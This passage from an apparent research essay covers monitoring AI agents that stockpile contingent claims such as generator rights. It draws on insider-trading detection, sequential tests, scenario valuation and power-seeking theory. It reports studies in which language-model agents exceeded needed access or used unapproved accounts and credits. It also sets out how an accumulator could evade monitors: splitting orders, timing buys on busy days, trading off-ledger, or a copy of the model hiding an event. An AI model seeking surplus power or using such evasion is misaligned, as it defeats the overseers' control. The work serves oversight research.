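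A monitor that watches only shares or only options would miss part of the position of an insider who trades both. In standard theory, a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by repeatedly buying and selling the share. Back (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and Options*, showed that this can fail when someone has private information, because adding an apparently redundant option to Kyle's continuous model changes the information that volume and prices carry and can make the share's volatility vary unpredictably. In a laboratory experiment based on this setting, Koedijk, de Jong and Schnitzlein, in *Stock Market Quality in the Presence of a Traded Option*, found that an insider trades aggressively in both markets.

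### Adding up weak evidence

Evidence builds up faster when a larger share of traders are informed. Pan and Poteshman give a formula for a market in which a fraction μ of traders are informed and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. Each trade adds an average of μ ln[(1 + μ) ÷ (1 − μ)] to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 230 trades if 10% of traders are informed, and about eight if half are. A monitor who can isolate one agent's orders therefore needs far fewer orders than one who sees only everyone's orders combined.

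*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) develops a way to decide when enough evidence has built up. Suppose 10% of an ordinary agent's orders are for standby claims that its task does not need, compared with 30% of an accumulating agent's orders. The monitor keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, of the probability of the orders so far if the agent is accumulating, divided by their probability if it is ordinary. Each order for an unneeded claim multiplies the ratio by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and any other order multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78.

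To catch 90% of accumulators and wrongly flag 1% of ordinary agents, the monitor needs an upper limit of about 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01) and a lower limit of about 0.1 (0.10 ÷ 0.99). It flags the agent at the upper limit, clears it at the lower one and otherwise waits for the next order. With these limits, the test takes about 25 orders on average to reach a decision on an accumulator. By then the agent would have bought seven or eight surplus claims, so the firm could step in long before the agent held forty.

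The sequential test's limits already account for checking after every order. A monitor who instead ran a fresh test every week, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 41% of ordinary agents within a year if the weeks were independent. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that the sequential test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with the same error rates.

The method has an encouraging precedent in medicine. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed that it could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients, well before the authorities did. Each death in a doctor's practice may look natural even when the total does not. However, the researchers already knew that Shipman was guilty, and deaths are easier to count than surplus claims.

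Wald and Wolfowitz's proof applies to a choice between two fully specified alternatives, so the monitor must know both the ordinary rate and the accumulator's rate in advance. With the figures above, evidence against an agent builds up only if surplus claims make up more than about 19% of its orders. An agent at 15% would usually be cleared, even though it buys surplus claims 50% more often than normal. An agent at 30% could keep all its claims and still get below the threshold by splitting each of its ordinary orders in two. MaxSPRT, a later version of the test, allows for a range of possible rates, but an agent could still dilute its record this way. Comparing claims with the firm's needs instead of the number of orders would prevent that.

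The calculation also assumes that each order is independent of the last. A storm warning breaks that assumption, because it leads ordinary agents to place several standby orders in a row.

The running ratio may also be slow to expose an agent that behaves normally for months before it foresees anything. If the monitor kept counting through 200 ordinary orders, the logarithm of the ratio would be about −23, and an agent that then began to accumulate would need about 150 more orders to bring it back to zero. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by resetting the logarithm to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that earlier ordinary orders don't offset later suspicious ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the logarithm passes a chosen limit.

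Every ordinary agent that keeps placing orders will eventually trigger a false alarm. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. Suppose the monitor sets the limit so that an ordinary agent triggers it once in every 10,000 orders. If 100,000 agents each place ten orders a week, the monitor will receive about 100 false alarms a week.

### Ten accumulators among 100,000 agents

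When accumulators are rare, even an accurate screen flags mostly ordinary agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100,000 agents are accumulating claims, and that a screen catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary agents. It flags 9 accumulators and about 1,000 ordinary agents, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If each review takes an hour, the monitor spends about 112 hours for every accumulator it finds.

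A second screen with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's, meaning that a mistake by one screen makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. It catches 90% of the 9 remaining accumulators and wrongly flags 1% of the 1,000 remaining ordinary agents.

| Agents flagged by | Accumulators | Ordinary agents | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
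| One screen | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent screens | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two overlapping screens | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |

The last row shows what happens if the screens tend to make the same mistakes. The second screen still flags 1% of ordinary agents overall, but it flags 30% of those the first screen wrongly flagged, so the monitor is left with about 300 innocent agents instead of 10.

Real screens are seldom independent, because the same innocent cause can trigger several of them. A hospital's purchasing agent may reserve many generators from many yards just before a storm. Screens for quantity, number of sellers and timing would all flag the agent, although the hospital is only preparing for bad weather. Screens that use the same ledger also share its errors. If the ledger lists one booking twice, every screen that counts bookings will be wrong.

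The screens may also miss the same accumulators. An agent that books trades through an account outside the ledger escapes every screen that relies on the ledger. If the firm instead requires two flags before investigating, and the screens are independent, it removes 990 false alarms but loses about one of the 9 accumulators that the first screen caught.

A second screen is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first. The first could use the ledger, and the second could compare the agent's stated forecast with its purchases. The hospital's agent would probably pass the second screen, since it can cite the hospital's needs and a public storm warning. An accumulator with a hidden forecast might fail it, unless it lied consistently.

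The figure of 10 in 100,000 also depends on treating the agents as separate cases, which is mostly reasonable for people but not for copies of one AI model. If one copy acquires a surplus claim when it sees a certain warning, thousands of others may do the same, and no test of an individual agent would flag a single surplus claim. A monitor with records from all the copies could find the pattern by adding their claims together.

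## Valuing a set of claims by the event that would make them pay

A monitor needs a common unit to add up claims from many purchases or many copies of an agent. Because it can learn so little from the money spent, a better unit is scenario value, which is what a set of claims would be worth if a given event occurred. The forty generator rights, for example, would be worth $200,000 in a long power cut. Clearing houses, which guarantee the trades on an exchange, have valued portfolios in a similar way for decades.

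### How clearing houses use scenarios

A clearing house loses money when a trader cannot pay, so it collects a security deposit, called margin, from anyone who might owe a large sum. A position's price is a poor guide to that sum, since someone who sells an option for $50 may lose thousands. Many clearing houses instead estimate it with SPAN (Standard Portfolio Analysis of Risk), a method from 1988. CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* explains that SPAN estimates the most a portfolio might reasonably lose, usually over one trading day.

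SPAN groups all the contracts that depend on the same thing, such as every future and option on the S&P 500 share index. It then calculates what each contract would gain or lose in 16 scenarios, which CME Group's *Risk Arrays* lists. In the first 14, the price stays the same or moves up or down by one third, two thirds or all of a range that the clearing house considers reasonably likely. SPAN tests each of these seven cases with both a rise and a fall in volatility (how much the market expects the price to swing). The last two scenarios are extreme moves of three times the range, and SPAN counts only 30% of the loss from them. The group's largest total loss across the 16 scenarios is the main part of its margin. Other charges cover imperfect offsets between contracts and the extra risk as physical delivery approaches.

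Suppose a futures price is $100, the range is $6, and a trader has sold an option to buy at $115 that is about to expire. In the first 14 scenarios the price never exceeds $106, so the seller loses nothing. In the extreme rise the price reaches $118 and the seller loses $3, of which SPAN counts 90 cents. If the trader had instead sold an option to buy at $120, none of the 16 scenarios would show a loss. CME Group acknowledges this gap in *SPAN Generates 16 Risk Scenarios, Shocking Price and Volatility, to Determine Margins*, and applies a minimum charge to anyone who has sold such options.

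A monitor for accumulation can use the same arithmetic but must look for gains instead of losses. Someone who only buys options can lose no more than the price paid, so SPAN requires no further margin, however many they hold. The monitor also needs more extreme scenarios than SPAN's, because the generator rights would be valued at zero under ordinary price moves. SPAN's successor is closer to what a monitor needs. According to CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality*, it adds separate amounts for stress, liquidity and concentration.

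### Starting from the payoff

A price can only rise or fall, but many different events could make generators or hotel rooms scarce. Financial regulators have a method that doesn't require choosing the event first. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing* requires UK banks to test their business plans "to failure". They must identify circumstances that would make the plan unviable, assess how likely those circumstances are, and act if the risk is unacceptably high. As the Open Risk Manual's *Reverse Stress Testing* explains, this reverses an ordinary stress test by starting with the damage and looking for events that could cause it. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends the method for finding weaknesses that conventional tests may miss.

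A monitor would start from a large gain to the agent, rather than from a ruinous loss as a bank does, and look for the event *e* that maximizes the scenario value of the agent's holdings. That value is *V*(*e*) = Σ *n*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*e*), where *n*ᵢ is the number of claims of type *i* the agent holds and *v*ᵢ(*e*) is the value of each in event *e*.

The agent might also hold 20 fuel-delivery slots, which cost $50 each, and ten free reservations for hotel rooms outside the region. The monitor lists events that could make each claim useful, estimates each claim's value in each event, and adds up the values for each event.

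| Claims held | Cost | Long power cut | Refinery strike | Winter festival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 generator rights | $8,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 20 fuel-delivery slots | $1,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 10 hotel rooms | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Total | $9,000 | $212,000 | $16,000 | $23,000 |

On their own, the fuel slots would be worth most in a refinery strike and the hotel rooms during a festival. But together, the claims would be worth nine times as much in a power cut as in any other event. The monitor can calculate this without having predicted a power cut or rated one as likely.

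However, the monitor needs to have power cuts on its list of events. Event contracts make this easy because they name the event, but linking a generator right to power cuts requires knowing what generators are for. A language model could draft the list, although a copy of the agent's own model might leave out an event that the agent was hiding. The values are also rough guesses, but that matters less here because the power cut is so far ahead of the other events that it would still rank first if the monitor had overestimated its value fivefold.

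### Three numbers for forty generators

Every set of claims pays most in some event, so identifying the event is not evidence of wrongdoing. The monitor also has to judge whether the position is unusual, and three numbers can help.

The ratio of scenario value to cost is $200,000 ÷ $8,000, or 25, which is one divided by the break-even probability of 4%. It measures how cheap the bet is regardless of size, so it is the same for three rights as for forty. For free reservations it is infinite. A monitor can use the ratio to decide which kinds of claim to watch, but not which buyers to suspect.

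The agent's share of regional supply, 80%, measures how much harm it could do to others. The third number is the ratio of the agent's holdings to the firm's needs, which is about 13.

The table below compares the agent with four innocent buyers, taking each as a separate case.

| Buyer | Rights held | Generators needed | Value ÷ cost | Share of supply | Holdings ÷ need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
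| The firm, with no spares | 3 | 3 | 25 | 6% | 1 |
| The firm, allowing for unreliable yards | 6 | 3 | 25 | 12% | 2 |
| A nervous café owner | 4 | 1 | 25 | 8% | 4 |
| A group of hospitals | 20 | 20 | 25 | 40% | 1 |
| The agent | 40 | 3 | 25 | 80% | 13 |

A screen for ratios above 10 would flag all five. A screen for shares above 25% would flag the agent and the hospitals, and one for holdings above three times need would flag the agent and the café owner. Of the five, only the agent would exceed both the share and need limits. But an emergency contractor with 30 rights, all for future clients, would also exceed both if the monitor counted only the contractor's own buildings when measuring need.

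One objection is that such screens penalise prudence. Preparing for a disaster means buying things that are valuable only if it happens, so the best-prepared buyers will have high scenario values. If a purchasing manager has to justify every spare generator, the firm may end up with too few.

The firm can reduce this problem by stating its needs beforehand. Before winter, it could record that it needs three generators and will accept up to six because yards sometimes fail to deliver. The agent could then buy six without questions, and the monitor would review only purchases beyond that. The hospitals would record 20, and the contractor would list its clients. Someone other than the agent must set the figure, since an agent that wanted forty generators could state a need for forty. If a storm forecast changes the need, a person can raise the limit and note the reason.

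This works less well for needs that nobody anticipated, for which spare capacity can be most valuable. A firm could leave some room for such needs, but an agent accumulating claims could use that room too.

### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

AI safety researchers have developed a related idea for agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward. Designers often leave something important out of the reward, so an agent may do damage that its designers never thought to forbid. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which charges the agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. The designer chooses a set of these auxiliary goals, and the penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

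Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is the total future reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's own reward *R* then becomes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Scale(*s*)

where λ sets how cautious the agent should be, and Scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

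The penalty uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that the agent could push into a corner and be unable to get out. With the full method, the agent behaved well in all five, even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated. When it was penalized only for losing ability, it disabled the off-switch.

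Even a cheap option adds to what its holder could do, so the penalty could register it at purchase. Suppose an agent holds rights to three generators and is considering buying rights to a fourth. One auxiliary goal rewards it for each generator it controls during a power cut. The calculation assumes that a power cut will come and that other customers will have taken every unreserved generator by then. The agent would then control four generators if it buys and three if it does nothing, so the penalty is 1.

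The basic formula would miss this because it compares buying with doing nothing for only one step. An agent that does nothing today can still buy the right tomorrow, so buying today hardly changes its prospects under the auxiliary goal, and the penalty is close to zero. Turner and colleagues found the same problem with the off-switch. An agent with two chances to disable it gets a penalty of only 1 for using the first, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250 at the discount rate in their experiments. Their solution is to compare a longer future in which the agent acts and then does nothing for several steps with one in which it does nothing throughout. For the generator rights, both futures would have to run until the power cut, when it is too late to buy.

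The scaling can also favour a hoarder. If Scale is the agent's total under inaction, the penalty is λ ÷ 3 for the fourth right but only λ ÷ 39 for the fortieth, so it shrinks as the hoard grows. The designer can avoid this by using another scale that Turner and colleagues suggest, the penalty for some mild action. If the mild action is buying one right, the penalty is λ for every right. That includes the first three, which the firm needs, so this method can penalise prudence too.

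The penalty fails if the auxiliary goals leave out the trigger event. Suppose the goals are to ship parcels, keep the warehouse tidy and hold cash, all judged in ordinary weeks. Buying forty rights would affect only the cash goal, by $8,000, so the penalty would measure little besides their cost. Including power cuts at their real probability may not help either. At the break-even probability of 4%, a right's average payout equals its price, so buying it would not change the score on a goal of maximising expected wealth. The designer has to judge the goal as if the power cut had happened, and so faces the same problem as the monitor of choosing the right events.

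### Theorems about power

A penalty of this kind matters more if most goals give an agent a reason to collect options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this mathematically. They defined the power of a state as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

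Here *V*\* is the best total reward the agent can achieve starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot change. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over goals. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose either of two outcomes and stay in it has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

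Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if one action leaves open every option that another does and more, the first is optimal for most goals. Here "most" means that if we shuffle which outcomes receive which rewards in any goal, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the action with fewer. Since shutdown leaves an agent with no options, avoiding it is optimal for most goals. They also conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

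A free reservation fits this result fairly well, because its holder keeps all its earlier options and can also take the room, but a $200 generator right does not, because the agent gives up whatever else $200 could have bought. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a more general limit. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, but one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney expects the idea to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is far more than it would get by cornering the generator market.

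*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems do not show that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. They mainly concern avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to seizing resources is only a conjecture. Thorstad also shows that a designer could reverse the result by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most goals would favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting options is a poor way to predict what it will do. Finally, an agent acts on its actual goals, so how it would act on shuffled versions of them is weak evidence of what it will do.

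Thorstad adds that people have many uses for money, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. That restraint is probably weaker for cheap claims, since booking a spare generator breaks no obvious moral rule. Even so, the theorems do not establish how many agents will accumulate claims, so they cannot replace a measured base rate.

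### Tests on language models

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured something close to an agent's holdings relative to its needs. They had seven language models administer a Linux computer, defined the minimum access and resources each task required, and looked for actions that exceeded that minimum. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, often started later tasks in the queue without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute this partly to hallucination.

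The researchers revised their judges' instructions because the judges at first flagged too much. They also told the judges to ignore unneeded administrator privileges where using them was standard practice. If need is this hard to define for a short task on one computer, a firm should expect disputes about how many generators it needs.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents break rules when doing so is useful. In one of its seven tasks, a cloud service is running out of budget and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent can run a job through a higher-quota account it is not supposed to use. Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the legitimate route raised the rate from 4 to 37 in 210 runs, while telling the agent that success was critical made no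 difference. When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task cut the rate by 7.6 percentage points.

These agents mostly took what they needed for their current task, usually after trying the official route. This is some evidence that agents do this because it is useful, but not that they stockpile for a future event. Neither study gave agents contingent claims to buy.

Measuring an agent's influence from its past behaviour could miss such claims altogether. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much an agent's actions shape later states, averaged over the states it encounters. Before the power cut, the agent would not have encountered one, so the forty rights would probably add little to the estimate.

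In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a method derived from attainable utility preservation on language models. It replaces the *Q*-values with scores from several AI overseers. It also raises λ after each violation and lowers it after each safe action. In a text-based adventure game, the method cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing game reward. But they warn that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An accumulator's purchases may look harmless until the power cut, and raising λ after that would be too late.

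## Studies of options trading before takeovers, attacks and data breaches

Share options leave far better records than generator rentals, so researchers have looked for unusual buying before hundreds of events that made options valuable. In *Network-based Anomaly Detection for Insider Trading*, Kulkarni, Mani and Domeniconi (2017) recount one case from an earlier study by Donoho. Call volume in Pharmacia, a drug company, had stayed below 1,500 trades but rose above 8,000 in the days before Pfizer announced it was buying the company. An option that cost $0.55 before the announcement would have sold for $4.10 three days later.

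A single case could be a coincidence, so most studies apply the same procedure to many events. Researchers choose a kind of event whose date few people should know in advance, such as a takeover announcement. For each event, they estimate how many options would normally trade in the preceding weeks, subtract that from the number that traded, and calculate how often chance would produce an excess that large. At the usual 5% significance level, the test should flag about one ordinary period in twenty.

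### Takeovers

Takeovers suit this design because the target company's share price almost always jumps, which makes call options on it more valuable. In *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017) studied 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. The average offer was 31% above the previous day's share price. They used trading from 90 to 30 days before each announcement to work out how option volume normally varied with the share price, the wider market and expected volatility. They compared actual volume in the final 30 days with the volume this relationship predicted.

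Trading volume in call options was abnormally high before 467 of the takeover announcements, or 25%. The excess was largest in calls that let the holder buy at a price above the current share price. These are the cheapest calls and gain most from a sudden jump in the share price. Augustin and colleagues estimated that the probability of the overall pattern arising by chance was at most one in a million.

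They then looked for public explanations. News or rumours preceded only 40 of the 467 deals, and unusual trading in the company's shares preceded 181. No registered insider, such as a director, reported an option trade in the final 30 days. After they removed every deal with a possible public explanation, 236 remained, or 13% of all takeovers.

Someone with a good private forecast would trade in the same pattern as an insider. Augustin and colleagues consider forecasting an unlikely explanation, because public data predicted takeovers poorly and most of the excess trading came in the last five to ten days, so a forecaster would have had to predict the date as well. Their argument depends on how well people and simple statistical models could forecast at the time, and a better forecaster might be able to predict both the takeover and its date.

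A more serious problem is that the test produced too many false positives. The researchers matched each target with a company that had similar share trading but no takeover, and the test flagged 13 to 14% of these companies instead of the expected 5%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 250 of the 1,859 targets even if no takeover had been coming, which is more than half of the 467 it did flag. Options trading before takeovers was still unusual, because the average excess was about 11,000 call contracts for the targets and only about 1,000 for the matched companies.

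The best way to check such a test is with labelled cases, in which an investigation or court record indicates what the trader knew. Augustin and colleagues searched more than 8,000 litigation notices from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that it had brought insider-trading cases over 154 of the takeovers, or 8.3%. The option-volume test flagged 43 of those 154, or 28%, barely more than the 25% it flagged among all takeovers. Of the 154 cases, 90 involved options, so the test missed at least 47 cases of alleged insider trading in options.

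Augustin and colleagues instead argue from the same figures that regulators may be overlooking a useful warning sign, because the SEC took action over so few of the flagged deals and was no more likely to sue when option volume was abnormal. They also point out that the trades in the SEC's cases resemble the excess trading in their sample. The typical defendant bought calls with less than two months to run, at an exercise price about 7% above the share price.

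Both explanations may be partly right. The SEC sues only when it has enough evidence, so many guilty traders probably never appear in its records. An insider's order can also be too small to stand out from everyone else's, and the average case had four defendants, who could divide the buying among them. A monitor that tracks only total volume would therefore probably miss many real cases.

Chesney, Crameri and Mancini (2015) start from the trades instead of the events, looking for trades that open unusually large positions, do not appear to be hedges and go on to make large gains. Augustin and colleagues report that this method linked six unusual transactions to merger announcements. A monitor could check a position's size and look for a hedge straight away, but would have to wait for the event to see the gains.

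### Data breaches

In a data breach, unlike a takeover, the person who buys the options may also have caused the event. A hacker can break into a company and buy put options on its shares before the news comes out. Mitts and Talley, in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), compared hacked companies with similar companies that had not disclosed a breach. They found abnormal option trading volume and abnormal numbers of outstanding contracts before the disclosures.

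The results suggest that some people trade on advance knowledge of breaches, but market totals don't show who they are. The buyer could be the hacker, an employee of the breached company or someone at a security firm investigating the attack. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require account records and probably evidence from outside the market.

### The airline trades of September 2001

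On September 6, 2001, about 25 put options on United Airlines' parent company traded for every call option. On September 10, the ratio for American Airlines was about six to one. The next day, terrorists hijacked and crashed planes from both airlines. When the stock market reopened a week later, both companies' shares fell by about 40%. Several well-known academics and traders said publicly that somebody had probably known about the attacks in advance.

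Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, tested how unusual trading in the two airlines' options was before the attacks. For each of three measures, Poteshman took the highest value that either airline reached in the four trading days before the attacks and ranked it against data for options on the 1,000 largest US companies from January 1990 to early September 2001.

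| Measure | Percentile among single days | Percentile among four-day highs |
|---|---|---|
| Puts traded for each call | 97th | 89th |
| Bets on a fall minus bets on a rise, as a share of trading | 80th | 49th |
| Puts bought, compared with the previous six months | 99th | 96th |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because the highest of four days will naturally look extreme beside a single day. The ratio of puts to calls, which newspapers had quoted, is also a poor measure because it does not distinguish buying from selling, so a sold put counts as a bet on a fall. When Poteshman corrected for this, trading before the attacks was ordinary, at the 49th percentile.

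Only the purchases of puts still looked unusual. Poteshman gave this measure the most weight because buying puts is the simplest way to profit from a fall, and he concluded that the evidence was consistent with trading on advance knowledge. But in an average four-day period, about 40 of the 1,000 companies would rank at least as high. Choosing the higher of two airlines also raises the probability of such a result by chance from 4% to about 8%, if the airlines are independent.

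Poteshman also describes a clear false alarm. On November 7, 2001, the ratio of puts to calls for American Airlines reached 7.74, higher than before the attacks. Three trading days later, one of the airline's planes crashed in New York. Investigators almost completely ruled out terrorism.

The SEC began investigating the September trades the day after the attacks. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, the investigation involved more than 40 SEC staff at various times and examined over 9.5 million transactions. It found an innocent explanation for every suspicious trade.

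One US investment adviser bought 95% of the United puts on September 6, because it expected airlines in general to do badly. On September 10 it also bought 115,000 shares in American Airlines, which then lost 40% of their value. A hedge fund bought more than a third of the United puts on September 7, but it also owned 29,000 United shares and lost $85,000 overall when the market reopened.

The surge in American Airlines puts on September 10 was largely due to an investment newsletter that had recommended them the day before. The SEC interviewed 28 buyers, and 26 said they bought because of the newsletter. Another 27 buyers were on its subscriber list. Poteshman's measure of put buying was also highest on September 10, so the newsletter probably explains much of the one result that still looked unusual.

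An offshore investor who made $5 million by betting against the US market looked just as suspicious, but had lost $8 million on the same strategy in the previous six months. A record of failed bets is useful evidence of innocence, but a search that begins with the winning trade will miss it.

A 2003 memo by Greenburg, *FBI Briefing on Trading*, records that a Chicago market maker who had handled several large orders for United puts disagreed with the regulators and insisted that the orders were suspicious. FBI agents in New York followed up the SEC's leads with 25 to 30 interviews and found nothing to support this claim.

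The traders' holdings are better evidence than what they said in interviews. A fund that knew about the attacks could have invented a reason for buying puts, but it is unlikely to have bought or kept airline shares as well. A monitor that added up the scenario value of everything the hedge fund held would have calculated a loss, and could have cleared the fund without an interview.

That method would not have cleared the newsletter's subscribers if they held only puts. Their purchases looked coordinated because they had all read the same advice, so a monitor needs to know what buyers read as well as what they bought.

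### Testing the standard measures on illegal trades

Economists often measure informed trading by the cost of trading shares, without using options data. Kyle's model implies that this cost rises when insiders are active. Common measures include Kyle's λ, or price impact, and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell.

In *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, Ahern checked measures of informed trading against illegal insider trades. When the inside information would soon become public, only two measures reliably predicted insider trading: the imbalance between buying and selling, and the effective spread, which reflects what traders actually pay. When the information would stay private for longer, none of the measures worked, because insiders waited until the shares were easy to trade.

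Even the short-term result may be fragile, because in an earlier version of the study Ahern listed a pattern in the sequence of orders alongside the imbalance, instead of the effective spread.

The measures can even fall when informed trading rises. In *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) studied investors who were building stakes large enough to require public disclosure. When these investors bought aggressively, the shares appeared easier to trade, and measures such as Kyle's λ were lower than usual, which would normally indicate less informed trading.

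Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2015), in *Chasing Private Information*, examined 3,586 illegal trades and found a strong signal of informed trading in option markets and a weak one in share markets. Volume was generally more informative than price, and the most reliable measures combined option and share volume. These results are more encouraging than the low detection rate in the takeover study, but a signal that is strong on average across thousands of trades may still be too weak to identify a single case.

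Ahern's result is the more worrying for anyone monitoring an AI agent. An agent that foresees a power cut months ahead can choose when to buy, because its information stays useful for a long time. It could place its orders on days when many others are booking generators, just as the insiders waited for busy markets.

### The UK's market cleanliness statistic

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, publishes the results of a similar test every year. Its market cleanliness statistic is the share of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal rise in the target's share price during the previous two days. According to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*, the figure for 2025 was 41.1%.

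Insiders did not necessarily trade before 41% of takeovers. The FCA points out that analysts or journalists may have correctly guessed the target. In November 2024 the FCA adopted a method that gives systematically higher figures than the old one, so older figures are not comparable.

A rise in a company's share price sometimes causes the takeover announcement. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* reports that press speculation or share price movements forced 40% of the announcements that began UK takeover offers in 2024. If a company has to make an announcement because its share price has jumped, that announcement will count towards the FCA's 38% figure, whatever caused the jump.

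The FCA's measure of trading volume covers a wider range of price-sensitive announcements and gives a much lower figure. Volume rose abnormally before 154 of 1,898 announcements in 2025, or 8.1%. A test at the 5% level would flag about 95 of the 1,898 by chance, so if the FCA uses that level, more than half of the 154 could be noise.

A third measure counts trading by individual participants who do not normally trade the instrument, who traded much more than usual in the direction of the coming news, and who made a significant profit. In 2025 this was 5.5% of the trading that the FCA considered worth reviewing, which was 0.5% of all trading. The measure therefore picks out roughly one part in 3,600 of UK trading, a small enough share for people to investigate.

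A firm could use part of this measure on the day of a purchase by checking whether its agent normally buys that kind of claim. The other two conditions depend on the news and the profit, so the firm can apply them only after the event.

### Running the tests before the event

All these tests of takeovers and attacks begin with an event the researcher already knows about. A monitor would have to run the same test on every company, every month, without knowing which would be taken over. If 4 of 1,000 companies were going to announce a takeover next month, the volume test would flag one of the four, along with 130 to 140 of the others, at the rates in the takeover study.

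Knowing the date also helps researchers define normal trading. Augustin and colleagues knew when each announcement came, so they could treat the period from 90 to 30 days before it as normal. A monitor that doesn't know the date would have to use a moving baseline, and if an agent bought a few claims each week, its purchases would gradually become part of that baseline.

Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation*, trained a detector on 2022 data from options on an Indian share index, set its thresholds using 2023 data, and ran it on all 209 trading days in their 2024 data. It flagged all ten days on which the Indian regulator had identified manipulation, but also 31 others, so 24% of its alerts matched a known case. The share of alerts that were correct may be higher, because the regulator may have missed some manipulation.

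Quiet accumulation would probably be harder to detect than the manipulation in the Indian case. Most of that manipulation forced prices up and let them collapse within a single day, whereas a careful accumulator tries not to move the price. The manipulation also affected about one trading day in twenty, far more often than takeovers or attacks occur in most markets.

Even a correct alert may leave little time to act. In the SEC's takeover cases, the median illegal option trade was made 11 days before the announcement, while the SEC took an average of 644 days to announce its first legal action. To stop an agent that is accumulating options, a monitor would have to sort through false alarms and find the right account in less than two weeks.

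## Studies of prediction-market bets placed before the news

Studies of option trading mostly rely on market totals, which can show that somebody bought early but not who. But on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, anyone can look up the bets and follow an account from its first trade to its last.

### A public record of every bet

Polymarket lists event contracts and settles the trades on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Traders use wallets, accounts identified by a string of characters instead of a name. The public records include the time and size of each trade, the wallets on both sides and which side was buying (Nechepurenko, *ForesightFlow*, 2026).

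In share markets, researchers usually have to infer from prices whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of 1.2 billion trades in 1.3 million markets, reports that errors in this classification severely distort standard estimates of informed trading.

The ledger doesn't show when one person owns many wallets, or when an apparent bet is a hedge against something the trader holds elsewhere. Nechepurenko reports that the index researchers usually search also fails on some of the largest markets.

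Event contracts are especially attractive to someone who knows when an event will happen. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) compares 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A "Yes" contract covering more than a week cost $0.43 on average, while one for a single day cost $0.10. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would have earned a profit of about $1,325 on the longer contract and $9,000 on the single-day contract.

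### Five signals and 210,718 suspicious bets

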